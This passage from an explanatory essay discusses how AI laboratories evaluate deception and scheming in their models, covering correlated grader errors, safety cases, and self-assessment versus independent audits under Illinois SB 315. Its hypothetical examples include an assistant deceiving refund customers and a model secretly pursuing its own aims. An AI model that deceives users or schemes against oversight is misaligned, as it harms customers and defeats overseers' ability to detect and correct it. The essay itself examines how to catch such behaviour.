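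Some of these items were ambiguous because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders were also equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. People share errors too, but a laboratory that can get only one more opinion will probably learn more from a careful person than from another model.

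### A laboratory that avoids AI in its own work

Some researchers who evaluate AI systems would rather not use them as graders at all. The *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) makes not using generative AI the default at the AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group that evaluates AI systems. Members who want to use it must justify it, consider alternatives first, and think about whether they could still account for their work. The lab strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses or synthesise findings, but is more open to AI-written code when a researcher has set the design.

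The lab has ethical reasons for its caution, including AI's environmental harm and the exploitation of workers, which would apply even if AI systems graded perfectly. It also asks how far anyone can trust findings that depend on models their developers have since withdrawn. A lab could avoid that problem by grading with an open model and keeping a copy.

Kirgis and colleagues' results support the lab's distinction between code and ideas, since their agents managed all the engineering but chose and interpreted experiments badly. Chen and colleagues' results are evidence that the distinction doesn't apply everywhere, since their agents proposed methods that also worked on hidden tests, though only after people had decided what the tests should measure.

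Avoiding AI graders also makes rare deception easier to miss. If one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive and people have time to read 300, there is a 74 per cent chance that they will see no deceptive ones. Using an AI grader only to suggest which conversations to read would fit the lab's reasons for caution better than using it to estimate the deception rate.

### What a safety case consists of

Laboratories need research and evaluations partly to argue that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

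A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A laboratory that wants to release its model as an assistant that handles refunds could use an AI system to help with every step of the safety case, but some steps also need someone to make a decision and stand by it.

| Step | In the refund example | What an AI system could do | What a person or institution has to do |
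|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | The assistant is safe enough to handle refunds | Draft the claim and find vague terms | Decide which harms and uses it covers |
| Divide the claim | The assistant rarely deceives customers, and staff would stop serious harm in time | Propose smaller claims and look for gaps | Confirm that together they support the main claim |
| Supply evidence | Graded test conversations and emergency drills | Run tests, grade answers and write reports | Check a random sample of the grades |
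| Connect evidence to claims | The test conversations resemble real ones | Compare the two and search for counterexamples | Judge whether the differences matter |
| Combine the evidence | Several studies all point to a low risk | Calculate the risk under stated assumptions | Judge which studies could be wrong together |
| Accept the remaining risk | Some customers will still be deceived | Estimate how many, and compare alternatives | Decide whether to release, and answer to those harmed |

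The last step, deciding whether to accept the risk, is different in kind from the others. Suppose the evidence supports a rate of at most one harmful deception in 10,000 conversations, and the assistant will handle a million conversations a day. Up to 100 customers a day might then suffer harm. Good tests can justify a reader in believing that estimate, whoever or whatever ran them, but the estimate doesn't determine whether 100 is acceptable. Someone has to accept that risk on the customers' behalf, and customers who lose money can reasonably demand an explanation and compensation. An AI system could recommend a decision, but it can't yet answer for one in this way.

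Whoever accepts the risk relies heavily on the previous step, where mistakes are easy to miss. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten AI-written papers that each give some evidence that a model is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. Suppose the laboratory initially puts the chance of scheming at 50 per cent. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model is not scheming, and has a 50 per cent chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

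Now suppose that all ten papers assume the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10 per cent chance the theory is false. If it is false, every paper would be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. This possibility raises the chance of scheming to about 9 per cent, roughly 90 times higher, even though nobody has made a mistake in any single paper. Further papers based on the same theory would hardly lower that chance. A study that tested the theory, or didn't depend on it, would be much more useful.

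AI systems make this problem worse because they can write many such papers quickly and may bring the same assumptions to each. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that methods from forecasting and existing safety cases may help, such as diagrams showing which pieces of evidence depend on one another. An AI system could draw the diagram, but it might leave out an assumption it didn't recognise it was making.

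### Who answers for the result

Laboratories mostly assess their own systems. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a survey published on LessWrong, describes who signed off at the largest laboratories. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to company leadership and a board committee. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind had several internal councils. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's safety practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

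Under self-assessment, employees are accountable to the company, which is accountable to everyone else. The employees have the best access to the evidence, including discarded test runs, and can usually explain how they did the tests. But the company that judges whether a model is safe also loses money if the release is late, and outsiders see only what the company chooses or is required to publish.

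A laboratory can also let evaluators from an independent organization work inside it. They could watch the tests as they happen, rerun the grader with another company's model, and draw their random sample after the grading. They would answer to their own employer for those tests, and could lose their reputation by approving bad ones. But they would depend on the laboratory for access, and confidentiality rules might stop them from publishing what they find. Unless their agreement lets them block a release, they can only warn, and the laboratory still answers for accepting the risk.

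Illinois has chosen a third arrangement, which relies on audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an AI developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, starting in 2028. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the act the only American AI law that requires outside audits. The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the materials it needs. A draft federal bill would go further by having the government license and oversee the organizations that do such audits.

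The auditor checks whether the developer follows the safety framework it wrote. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must examine whether the company's internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, and that the public gets a summary. But Akerman, another law firm, points out that the law does not on its face let the state say which models are good or bad. The auditor is therefore accountable for its statement about compliance, while the developer remains responsible for whether the model is safe.

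Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Such a company may worry more about the published summary than about the fine.

The difference between these arrangements matters if the report of 12 deceptive conversations is badly wrong. Suppose there were really 44, and the laboratory released the model before anyone noticed. Under self-assessment, the employee who approved the report would have to explain the error to his managers, and the public might never hear of it. An outside evaluator who had worked in the laboratory would have to explain why she didn't reread some of the conversations that the grader had passed, or why nobody acted on what she found.

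If the laboratory's framework promised only to run an AI grader and report the result, an auditor under SB 315 might have no failure to explain, because the laboratory did what it promised. The auditor could have tested more if the framework had set a standard for the grader, such as missing no more than 10 per cent of a set of human-confirmed deceptions.
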